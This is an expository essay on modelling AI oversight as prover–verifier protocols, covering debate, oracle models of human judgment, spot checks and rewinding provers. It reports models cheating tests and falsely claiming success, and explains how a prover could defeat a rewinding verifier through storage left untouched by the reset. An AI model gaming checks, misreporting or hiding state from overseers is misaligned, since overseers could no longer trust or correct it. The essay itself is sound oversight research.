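# What is lost when AI oversight is modeled as a prover–verifier protocol

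## How overseeing an AI system becomes a prover–verifier protocol

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, exchanges messages with a much weaker party, the verifier, to try to convince it that a claim is true. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Since 2018, AI researchers have used it to model the situation of a person who must decide whether to accept the work of an AI system more capable than they are. Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The theorems about debate are exact, but they are about provers and verifiers, so what they imply for real judges and AI systems depends on what the protocol leaves out.

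### Work that people cannot check directly

Developers train an AI system partly by rewarding its good outputs and penalizing its bad ones, which requires someone who can tell them apart. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate for the system to imitate, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. Other tasks are too hard for most people to demonstrate but easy to judge. Few people could control each of a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it succeeded, which is enough to reward it. In the hardest tasks, a person can neither produce the answer nor recognize a correct one, because the behavior is too hard to follow or its flaws are too subtle to spot.

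*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgment determines what counts as right. Yet an expert who reads the whole contract produces just one training label. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent carrying out a social science study is even harder to supervise. Its instructions will not list every rule of good practice. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, pick the most surprising one and build the paper around it, and even an expert would have trouble detecting this from the finished paper.

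Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Rewarding whatever people approve of does not solve it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that such training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining ones cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. The paper also cites two developers' figures for coding tasks that had no solution, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the same behavior is more worrying in work that is harder to verify.

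### Provers, verifiers and two guarantees

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats the AI system as the prover and the person as the verifier. In the formal model, though, the verifier is a procedure that usually runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The claim always has the form "x belongs to L", where x is a string of symbols and L, called a language, is the set of all strings for which the right answer is yes.

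Let L be the set of whole numbers above 1 that are not prime. To show that 8,633 belongs to L, a prover can send the number 89. The verifier divides, gets exactly 97 and accepts. If 8,633 were prime, no message from any prover would pass the test. This protocol has both properties that theorists want, completeness (an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim) and soundness (a dishonest prover rarely gets it to accept a false one).

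With two competing provers the definitions change a little. Call the provers Alice, who argues that x belongs to L, and Bob, who argues that it does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two probabilities, c above one half and s below it, and require the following:

- **Completeness:** if x belongs to L, an honest Alice makes the verifier accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if x does not belong to L, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever Alice does.

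In the example with 8,633, the verifier ensured soundness by doing the division itself. In a debate, soundness against a lying Alice depends on an honest Bob who plays well. Without a competent Bob, the verifier has no soundness guarantee.

The exact values of c and s matter much less. If a protocol gives the right result two times in three, taking the majority result of 101 runs reduces the chance of a wrong result to below one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that errors in different runs are independent, but a judge who is mistaken about a question will be mistaken in every run.

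### The debate game

Irving and colleagues defined the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximizes its own probability of winning.

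The judge might be told to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Developers need the whole game only for training. In the 2018 proposal, they can afterwards stop at step 2 and use the answer.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's certainty does not end it, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

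The considerations for and against the two places form a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and the debate follows only one path down it. If both debaters choose their moves well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. A short debate could therefore, in principle, settle a question whose full justification no person could read. Debate also penalizes changing one's answer. If Alice answers the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, since Bob has already shown that Alaska was not the best choice.

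To prove anything about the game, theorists replace each real part with a mathematical one. The table shows the replacements in the 2018 paper and in the more detailed 2023 model by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| In practice | The 2018 model | The 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge | A polynomial-time algorithm, H | An efficient verifier that can put a few queries to an oracle, a black box standing for human judgment |
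| A question in ordinary language | "Does q belong to L?" | The same, except that membership may depend on the oracle's answers |
| Two AI debaters | Two players with unlimited computing power | Two provers, of which the honest one needs only limited computing power |
| Training by self-play | Optimal play | An honest strategy that wins against every opponent |
| The judge's verdict | One bit, always the correct output of H | One bit, correct with a probability above one half |

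In the first row, the person's role differs between the two models. H replaces the person completely, whereas the 2023 verifier is an algorithm that occasionally consults people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead makes the person the verifier, so its guarantees have to allow for errors in the person's checks.

### From P to PSPACE

The replacements let Irving and colleagues measure how much a debate adds to a judge. They did so by counting statements.

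With no statements, the judge just computes H(q). The class P consists of the questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer this way. The counterpart in machine learning is supervised learning, where the system copies answers that people supply.

With one statement, Alice sends some x, such as the factor 89, and the judge checks it. The answer is yes if there exists an x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this form make up NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. This corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system finds solutions that people can evaluate but could not have found.

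With two statements, Alice sends x, Bob replies with y, and the answer is yes if Alice has an x that wins against every reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". The vacation question fits this pattern if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice wins by naming a place x that the judge finds at least as good as every alternative y. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

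If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in any board game of polynomial length and simulations that run for exponentially many steps within that memory. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

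The theorem in the 2018 paper is that for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves L. The proof takes a few lines. By a textbook result, every such L has a polynomial-time H for which q belongs to L exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

with a polynomial number of variables. Make H the judge, let Alice choose the values after each ∃, and let Bob choose the values after each ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has a first statement that leaves her a good answer to anything Bob says, then another, until H outputs 1. If the formula is false, Bob always has a reply that leads to 0. Whoever wins under optimal play therefore reveals the answer.

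The argument relies mostly on the textbook result, and the idea behind that result is itself a debate. A machine with polynomial memory may run for an exponential number of steps, say 2ᵐ. Alice claims that it finishes with the answer yes. She has to state the contents of the machine's memory at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half of the run to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after m rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge checks against the machine's rules. Alice's halfway states are the ∃ moves and Bob's choices are the ∀ moves.

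Debate with such a judge also cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out optimal play by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, and each branch fits in polynomial memory. The paper therefore writes DEBATE = PSPACE. Li and colleagues trace the mathematics to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. By a 1992 theorem, a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, but that theorem fails once the computation has to consult a black box such as human judgment.

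### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with prime numbers, and the procedure is easy to follow when the numbers are small. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26.

The rules oblige her to say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. There are 15 primes up to 50. If Alice gives that number honestly, she commits herself to 11 primes from 51 to 100, where there are really 10. She could instead say 16 and 10, which moves the false number to the lower half. Her two numbers must add up to 26, and the judge can check the addition, so at least one of them is wrong whatever she says. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and Alice has to split that half in turn. One way the debate could go is this:

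| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 88, 2 above | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 82, 2 above | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 85, 1 above | 86–88 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 | 1 up to 87, 0 above | 86–87 |
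| 86–87 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 86, 1 for 87 | 87 |

Alice must now claim that 87 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 times 29, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 25 and split every count truthfully, she would have been right about the final number whichever path Bob chose.

The judge did seven additions and one primality test, where a direct count would have taken up to a hundred tests. The difference grows quickly with the size of the range. For the primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 333 rounds and again ends with a single test, while a direct count takes roughly 10⁵⁰ steps even with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. But someone still has to do that count, because Bob can pick the false half only if he knows the true numbers. In the 2018 model he can know them because both debaters have unlimited computing power.

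### Why lying has to be harder than refuting

In the prime game, a lie can always be exposed, because a false total means that the total for at least one half is also false, and repeated halving leads to a single number that the judge can test. Arguments in ordinary language lack this arithmetic structure, so Irving and colleagues had to assert a corresponding property, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hoped, the best strategy for both debaters would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

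Later authors have been more doubtful. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which has to be truthful, and that nothing ensures this in practice. The alignment team at UK AISI goes further, arguing in its research agenda that honesty can be intractably harder than deception in some debate games. The claim is therefore false as a general law about debates. It works better as a requirement for a good protocol, which is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it. Under their definition, the honest side must win with limited computation even when the dishonest side has no limit.

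Irving and colleagues also qualified the PSPACE theorem, describing their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and saying they did not expect any practical machine-learning system to solve everything in PSPACE. They claimed only that, if the analogy holds, the judge's weakness need not limit what people can supervise, and the limits lie in the AI systems and in the ability to train them. They listed two idealizations, a judge who never errs and debaters who can compute anything.

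Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question a different part of the analogy in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. An AI system that outperforms people has more likely done so because it has learned facts about the world that they have not. This is a serious objection to using the prime-counting debate as a model of oversight, because Bob's advantage over the judge there is pure calculation, whereas the advantage of an AI system that reviews a contract or a social-science paper may be mostly knowledge.

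### Harmless, repaired and unrepaired omissions

In its complexity theory agenda, UK AISI rates all existing debate protocols as insufficient in at least one way. Some of the omissions behind that rating matter much more than others.

Reducing every question to yes or no is mostly harmless, because a series of yes-or-no questions can recover a longer answer. For example, "How many primes are there up to 100?" can be answered with seven such questions. The first asks whether the count is at least 51, the next, if not, whether it is at least 26, and so on, with each answer roughly halving the possibilities. This standard method recovers any answer of polynomial length and requires only that a definite answer exists.

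A guarantee for debaters with unlimited computing power is of no use to anyone training a real model, which cannot perform 10⁵⁰ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by assuming that the debaters can write out their reasoning in a form that people with enough time and care could check in full. Under that assumption, the honest debater can win with polynomial effort. The assumption may be reasonable for a contract, but it may not hold for an argument that rests on intuition or on thousands of weak clues, in which case the theorem does not apply.

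Replacing training with optimal play remains a problem. A proof that Alice has a winning strategy doesn't provide a way for a neural network to find it. According to Lechner and colleagues, earlier theory largely passed over this problem by assuming that the debaters already know how the judge decides, when in practice they have to learn this from the verdicts.

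## The judge as a black box that answers queries

The 2018 model of debate replaces the judge with an algorithm, H, whose code the debaters know. Nobody has such code for a person. Anyone can ask a lawyer a question, but no one can write out the steps that led to the answer or run those steps on a different input. Later models therefore represent human judgment as an oracle, a function O that takes a string of bits (the query) and returns an answer in one step. The parties can query O but can't see how it produces its answers.

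The rest of the task remains an ordinary program. To review a contract, the program might ask the oracle whether each passage is acceptable and combine the answers into a verdict. An oracle can also stand for something other than a person's opinion. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory test that measures whether a drug candidate binds to its target.

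A theorem relativizes if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever function that oracle computes. The last condition matters because nobody knows which function describes human judgment, so a proof that relies on a special property of the oracle may not hold for real people.

### Why a single prover no longer suffices

The 1992 theorem about single provers is IP = PSPACE. IP, short for interactive proofs, is the class of problems whose answers one untrusted prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. The method behind the theorem turns logic into algebra, and a small example shows where it fails.

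Take the formula "x or y", where x and y are each 0 or 1. It is true for three of the four combinations, but a dishonest prover claims that it is true for all four. The verifier could simply try them, but with a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so it proceeds differently:

1. It replaces the formula with the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy, which equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false. The number of true combinations is now the sum of p over all four.
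2. It asks the prover for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The correct reply is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it sends something else, such as the constant 2.
3. It picks a random value for x from a finite field, a limited set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. Here the field is the numbers from 0 to 96, with every result reduced to its remainder on division by 97. Suppose the value is 5. The correct polynomial gives 6 and the prover's gives 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lie had at most one chance in 97 of matching the truth.
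4. The prover must now defend a wrong value at x = 5. The verifier treats y in the same way, picks 31, and computes p(5, 31) for itself. It gets 75, and the prover's final number is almost certainly different.

Suppose that O(x, y) is a lawyer's opinion on whether a client should sign a contract, instead of "x or y". Here x is 1 if the contract has an arbitration clause and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if it caps liability and 0 if it doesn't. The lawyer can give an opinion on all four combinations. But in the last step, the verifier needs the lawyer's opinion for x = 5 and y = 31, which don't describe any contract.

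Algebra offers a substitute. Exactly one polynomial of the required kind passes through the lawyer's four real answers, and its value at (5, 31) is 120·O(0,0) − 150·O(1,0) − 124·O(0,1) + 155·O(1,1). But computing this value takes all four answers, and for a question of 100 bits it would take 2¹⁰⁰. A prover with unlimited power could compute it, but the verifier couldn't check the result. A different method would not help either. In the 1990s, complexity theorists proved that, for an oracle with random answers, single-prover proofs cannot handle every problem in PSPACE, with probability one.

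Debate still works after the change because nobody has to turn the oracle into a polynomial. Alice and Bob make their moves as before, and H queries the oracle while computing the result at the end. Every query is about a contract that could exist, so the lawyer can answer it.

### What relativizing costs

Chen and colleagues start from a rule that UK AISI's alignment team set out in 2025: a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. The table shows what a polynomial-time verifier needs to decide three classes of problems, both without an oracle and with an arbitrary one.

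| Class of problems | Without an oracle | With an arbitrary oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP, where a solution may be exponentially long | Two provers who cannot talk to each other | Two competing provers, whom the verifier and the opponent can each question repeatedly without their remembering earlier answers |
| RE, where some program eventually confirms every yes | Two provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into storage of unlimited size |

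The arrangement in the second row is called cross-examination. The third row has no practical use, since no computer has unlimited storage.

In two of the rows the number of provers stays the same, and the protocols with an oracle differ mostly in needing stronger assumptions about the provers. The protocols without an oracle remain sound even if all the provers lie and have agreed on their lies beforehand. Those with an oracle need provers with opposed interests, at least one of whom argues for the truth and plays well.

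The rule is a heuristic. Nobody has defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and someone may yet find one that works for human judgment, which would be welcome because non-relativizing methods are often more powerful. The rule also doesn't apply where the verifier is a known program, as when Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train models that prove their answers correct to a fixed verification algorithm. Relativizing is also necessary but not sufficient. The provers and verifier all query the same oracle, which represents human intuition and its limits, so the setup doesn't represent the limits of a machine's intuition.

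### Doing without a truthful prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) objects that debate gives the verifier a powerful AI model as an ally, whereas oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model. Several 2026 papers therefore return to a single prover that nobody has to trust.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol works for all programs with oracles, and Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. Suppose a program asks a million unrelated questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing a single answer reverses the result. A verifier that repeats 1,000 of the questions has a 99.9% chance of missing the changed one, and it must repeat them all to be sure. Assuming that dishonest provers have limited computing power does not remove the problem.

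Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the programs. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer can lead to different questions. An answer then counts as changed only if it is wrong for the question the program actually reached.

Suppose a program asks a million questions, ε is 0.01, and a prover claims a false output. The protocol has three steps:

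1. The prover writes down all million questions with their answers and commits to this record, so that it cannot alter an entry later.
2. The prover shows that the program, given these answers, would ask these questions and produce the claimed output. With the answers filled in, no oracle is left in the program, so classical proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random, puts those questions to the oracle itself, and rejects if any answer differs.

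In step 2, the prover can succeed only with a record that leads to the false output. Because the computation is robust, such a record contains more than 10,000 wrong answers. Each random pick therefore has more than a 1% chance of finding a wrong answer, and the probability that all 200 picks miss is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,375 picks, it is below one in a million. These figures depend only on ε, so they would be the same for a program that asks a billion questions. In general, with 2/ε picks, the chance of missing every error is below 14%.

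The commitment in step 1 is essential because a prover that could wait for the verifier's choices would answer truthfully wherever the verifier looked and lie elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a hash tree, which cryptographically condenses the record into a short fingerprint the verifier can use to check any single entry. The guarantee then holds only against provers too weak to break the cryptography. Their other protocols for robust computations hold against provers with unlimited computing power but require much more work from the verifier.

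### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a handful of their answers would not mean much. Where a task is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The paper's first example, the legal contract, shows how much this leaves unresolved. If every passage has to be right, one changed answer turns a good contract into a bad one, so the computation tolerates no changes. Having several people judge each passage helps little. Suppose nine people judge each of 1,000 passages, and all of them approve every passage. Five changed answers about the same passage would reverse the verdict, so the computation tolerates four changes among the 9,000 answers, and ε is 4/9,000. The spot check then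 takes 4,500 questions, which is half as many as collecting every answer but far more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about each passage. A majority vote also doesn't correct mistakes that most of the nine people share.

The assumption fits better where a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are like this. They also point out that their verifier knows the program but is too weak to run it. People who oversee an AI system may be unable to write such a program because they don't know how to do the task.

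### Assumptions about the oracle instead

One can also allow every program and assume instead that the oracle, O, is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Chen and colleagues show that a single query then suffices, provided the verifier may query the oracle anywhere in that field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all of the program's questions and a polynomial F that encodes all of the answers. If F is not equal to O(G), the two agree at very few points, so the verifier picks a random point u and checks whether F(u) equals O(G(u)).

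This assumption supplies the answers that were missing from the proof of IP = PSPACE. It can hold for a database, because anyone who has the whole table can compute a polynomial that passes through its entries. It doesn't help with the lawyer, who still has no opinion about x = 5.

Chiesa and colleagues rely on digital signatures. A physician who serves as the oracle signs each judgment, and anyone with the physician's public key can check that the prover has reported it faithfully. The verifier no longer has to repeat any question, so the protocol works even for a computation in which a single answer determines the result. The protocol requires a signer whom everyone trusts and who keeps the signing key secret.

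Using signatures also requires the physician to answer every question the program asks. With a robust computation, an AI prover could write down the answers it predicts people would give, and the spot check would test those predictions. A predicted signature, however, would not be valid. Signatures therefore reduce the verifier's work but not the expert's, which suits a laboratory with automated tests better than a person.

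Chiesa and colleagues introduced signatures to protect confidential data. They proved that without signatures, no protocol for all computations with oracles can keep such data hidden from the verifier. The same is true of debate. This is because a question can reveal the data. For example, the verifier can't ask a laboratory whether a particular molecule binds to a target without knowing the molecule.

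### Resetting the prover

So far the verifier has dealt with the prover as an unknown party on a remote computer. A developer who oversees an AI model usually controls the machine it runs on, an advantage that classical prover–verifier models leave out. In particular, the developer can save the AI model's state and return to it later.

Guan and colleagues build this power into a new kind of protocol, the rewindable interactive proof. The prover again prepares a full record of questions and answers, but it sends neither the record nor a fingerprint. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for entry 4,112, then restores the saved state and asks for entry 870,003. The restored prover has no trace of the first request, so its answer about one entry cannot depend on which others the verifier has asked for. This commits the prover to its answers as firmly as if it had written the record down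 in advance. Guan and colleagues prove that a verifier who can reset one prover can check the same claims as a verifier with several provers who cannot communicate.

The protocol requires robustness, but it doesn't require a truthful prover or cryptography, and it is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. After the verifier processes the program once, the time it needs to check each further run barely depends on the program's size. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to that size. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage, because cryptographic methods rely on unproven assumptions, which AI systems are now testing.

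All of this requires that no memory survives the reset. Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. This condition may be easy to meet for a chatbot without tools. It is harder to meet for an agent that can write files, send messages or leave notes for another copy of itself, because the overseer would also have to restore every place where the agent left information. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses. The analysis does not count the work of restoration, although restoring a real model means copying its state before every query.

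Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image. It is correct for 59.4% of random six-pixel selections. The program ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and reported whether a majority of the guesses matched a given digit. The researchers used 50 images and varied the number of selections from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

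The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, and this number barely changed with program size. At the largest size it was 80, while direct evaluation needed 840,000 times as many. This follows from the spot-check formula. The programs tolerated changes to about 31% of the answers, and when that share is wrong, about 76 picks have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing every wrong answer. The gain in running time was smaller. The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only for programs with at least about seven million selections. At the largest size it took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

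The experiment confirms the resource estimates but does not show that such a task needs the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many selections itself. They also chose images whose smallest programs were already fairly robust. A convincing test would use a program that processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

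### What a count of queries leaves out

All of these results weight every query equally. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to the setting with two debaters and defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, across the input and the transcript, that the verifier must inspect to reach the right answer.

The verifier needs to read surprisingly few bits. Suppose its computation consists of m elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob either accepts or names one step that she got wrong. The verifier reads the number of that step, which takes log₂ m bits, then reads Alice's result for it and the two bits that went into it. For a computation of a million steps, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the verifier has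 to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits. No protocol can do much better, because an output that depends on every bit of the input requires at least log₂ n queries, and letting the verifier make random choices saves at most three queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an input of a million bits, for which they say about 20 queries suffice however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for an input of that size. If checking the debate takes a trillion steps, their method needs 43 bits, which is still very few.

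The method works only because everyone knows every step of the verifier's computation. The oracle model assumes we lack that knowledge about a human judge. If the disputed step is a human judgment about ten pages of a contract, somebody has to read all ten pages, roughly 240,000 bits of text instead of two bits. The paper lists human value judgments and opaque verifiers among its open problems. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

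The oracle models define correctness by human answers, whereas *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the person the verifier and treats the truth as independent of their answers. The reliability of each check depends on the person's expertise, how much effort they can spend on it, and how much material they have to keep in mind. An extra check still makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it now also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves less effort for the other checks.

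In one of the paper's examples, a person has to check a claimed product of two tables of numbers. In the model, the person multiplies the tables correctly only about 94% of the time, so a false claim could get through about 6% of the time, just above the 5% target. The person can instead run five quick tests, each of which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A single test misses a wrong product up to half the time, but a false claim passes all five only about 3% of the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes. A true claim still passes at least 91% of the time.

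The researchers assumed these reliabilities rather than measured them, and the comparison is sensitive to the assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they supposed, it would also meet both targets. The example still shows that counting queries can be misleading, since five checks were better than one only because each was much easier.

Small checks are not always easier, because a question taken out of a longer argument can lose its context. In earlier experiments described in the same paper, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

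The judge's answer can also depend on how a question is worded and when it is asked. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. Two phrasings of one question are different strings, so an oracle may answer yes to one and no to the other without violating the definition. A theorem that relativizes still holds for such an oracle, but its guarantee applies only to the answer to the phrasing that the program uses. Order effects are harder to fit into the definition. A lawyer may judge a passage more severely after reading 39 badly drafted ones than if she had read it first, and then there is no single answer for the function to return.

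Counting everything the lawyer has already read as part of the query would repair the definition, but spot checks would then save much less work. The fortieth passage and the 39 before it would form one long question with one answer. To spot-check that answer, the verifier would have to find a lawyer who had not seen the contract and have them read all forty passages.

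## Random and systematic errors in the judge's answers

Modeling the human judge as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each query leaves out two facts about people. Ten lawyers who read the same passage may split seven to three over whether it is acceptable, or all ten may agree and be wrong. If the split comes from independent differences between people, it is noise, and asking more people reduces its effect. A shared mistake is a systematic error, which asking again does not remove. Theorists have a debate protocol with a proof that covers noisy answers, but for systematic errors they have a model and a partial remedy.

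### What repetition can fix

Suppose that each answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and that the verifier follows the majority of 100 answers. The majority fails only if the share of right answers is 50% or less, at least 20 percentage points below the expected 70%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent yes-or-no answers falls short of its expected value by δ or more with probability at most e^(−2nδ²). With n = 100 and δ = 0.2, this bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.034%. The exact probability is even lower, about 0.002%.

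A second judge might also be right 70% of the time, but give the right answer every time on 700 of 1,000 questions and the wrong answer every time on the other 300. Asking each question once would not distinguish the two judges. If each judge answers every question 100 times, the first judge's majority verdicts will probably contain no errors, while the second judge's will contain 300.

Repetition can also make a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of lawyers share a misconception about a clause, a majority of 100 randomly chosen lawyers has at most a 14% chance of being right. With 1,000 lawyers, the chance is at most about two in a billion.

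### Debating over probabilities

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for a judge whose answers are noisy. They replace the fixed oracle with a stochastic one, which answers yes to each query with some probability, independently each time. Each query is like asking a randomly chosen person for their judgment. Developers already model human ratings this way when they train language models on them.

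A program M that consults such an oracle also has a random output. The right answer to a question x is yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3.

The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The program tells the reviewer to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a study has one is a matter for human judgment. Alice claims that the program's answer is yes, and Bob disputes it. They go through the computation one bit at a time:

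1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. If the bit is a human judgment, she is predicting what share of people would say yes. She might say that 75% would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. The debaters choose the bit by a joint coin flip. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, through a copy that cannot see the other's number. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. Because 0.43 is below 0.75, the bit is 1.
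3. Bob either accepts the step or challenges Alice's probability. A challenge ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, the verifier puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never challenges, the last bit decides the debate.

Without the coin flip, Alice could state honest probabilities and then always pick the outcome that suited her. No single pick would look suspicious, since a 25% event happens a quarter of the time. The sum in step 2 is uniformly random if either of the two numbers is, so neither debater can bias it alone.

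This leaves Alice one way to cheat. She can shift every probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. In a computation of T steps, shifts of around 1/T at each step can add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore applies only to programs that do not magnify small shifts. A program M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

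|P[M with O outputs yes] − P[M with O′ outputs yes]| < K · (the largest difference between O and O′ on any query),

where the difference on a query is the gap between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes. In words, if every probability moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics about a population. Suppose that 100 people each have a definite answer to a question, and then each becomes 1% likely to give the opposite answer. A program that reports the answer of one randomly chosen person changes its output probability by at most one percentage point, so K is about 1. A program that reports whether the number of yes answers is odd goes from always being right to being right only 57% of the time, so K is at least 43, and smaller shifts raise that bound toward 100. Brown-Cohen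 and colleagues argue that such a statistic is hardly worth asking for.

The Lipschitz condition allows every probability to be slightly off, while the robustness that Chen and colleagues require allows a small share of the answers to be completely wrong. The Lipschitz condition doesn't protect against even one such answer. If the oracle's answer is yes with certainty where it should be no, the largest difference in probability is 1, and for K of 1 or more the condition permits any change in the output.

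### How large a constant number of queries is

The theorem states that the verifier needs a number of human answers proportional to K², however long the computation is. Researchers summarize this as a constant number of queries, but the constant is large. The protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues sets d = 150K, rounded up, and after a challenge the verifier collects 192 · d² · log 100 answers. The proof uses the natural logarithm, so log 100 is about 4.6. For K = 1, this comes to 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million answers to a single question.

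| K | How close the measured share must be to Alice's number | Answers needed after one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percentage points | 20 million |
| 10 | 0.017 percentage points | 2 billion |
| 100 | 0.0017 percentage points | 200 billion |

The last column follows from the middle one. The verifier rejects Alice's number if the measured share differs from it by 1/(4d) or more. In the caffeine example with K = 1, Alice said 75%, so she wins only if the measured share lies between 74.83% and 75.17%. The tolerance has to be this narrow because an honest Bob lets small discrepancies pass, and their combined effect on the final answer must stay below one percentage point. Measuring a share twice as precisely takes four times as many answers, which is where K² comes from.

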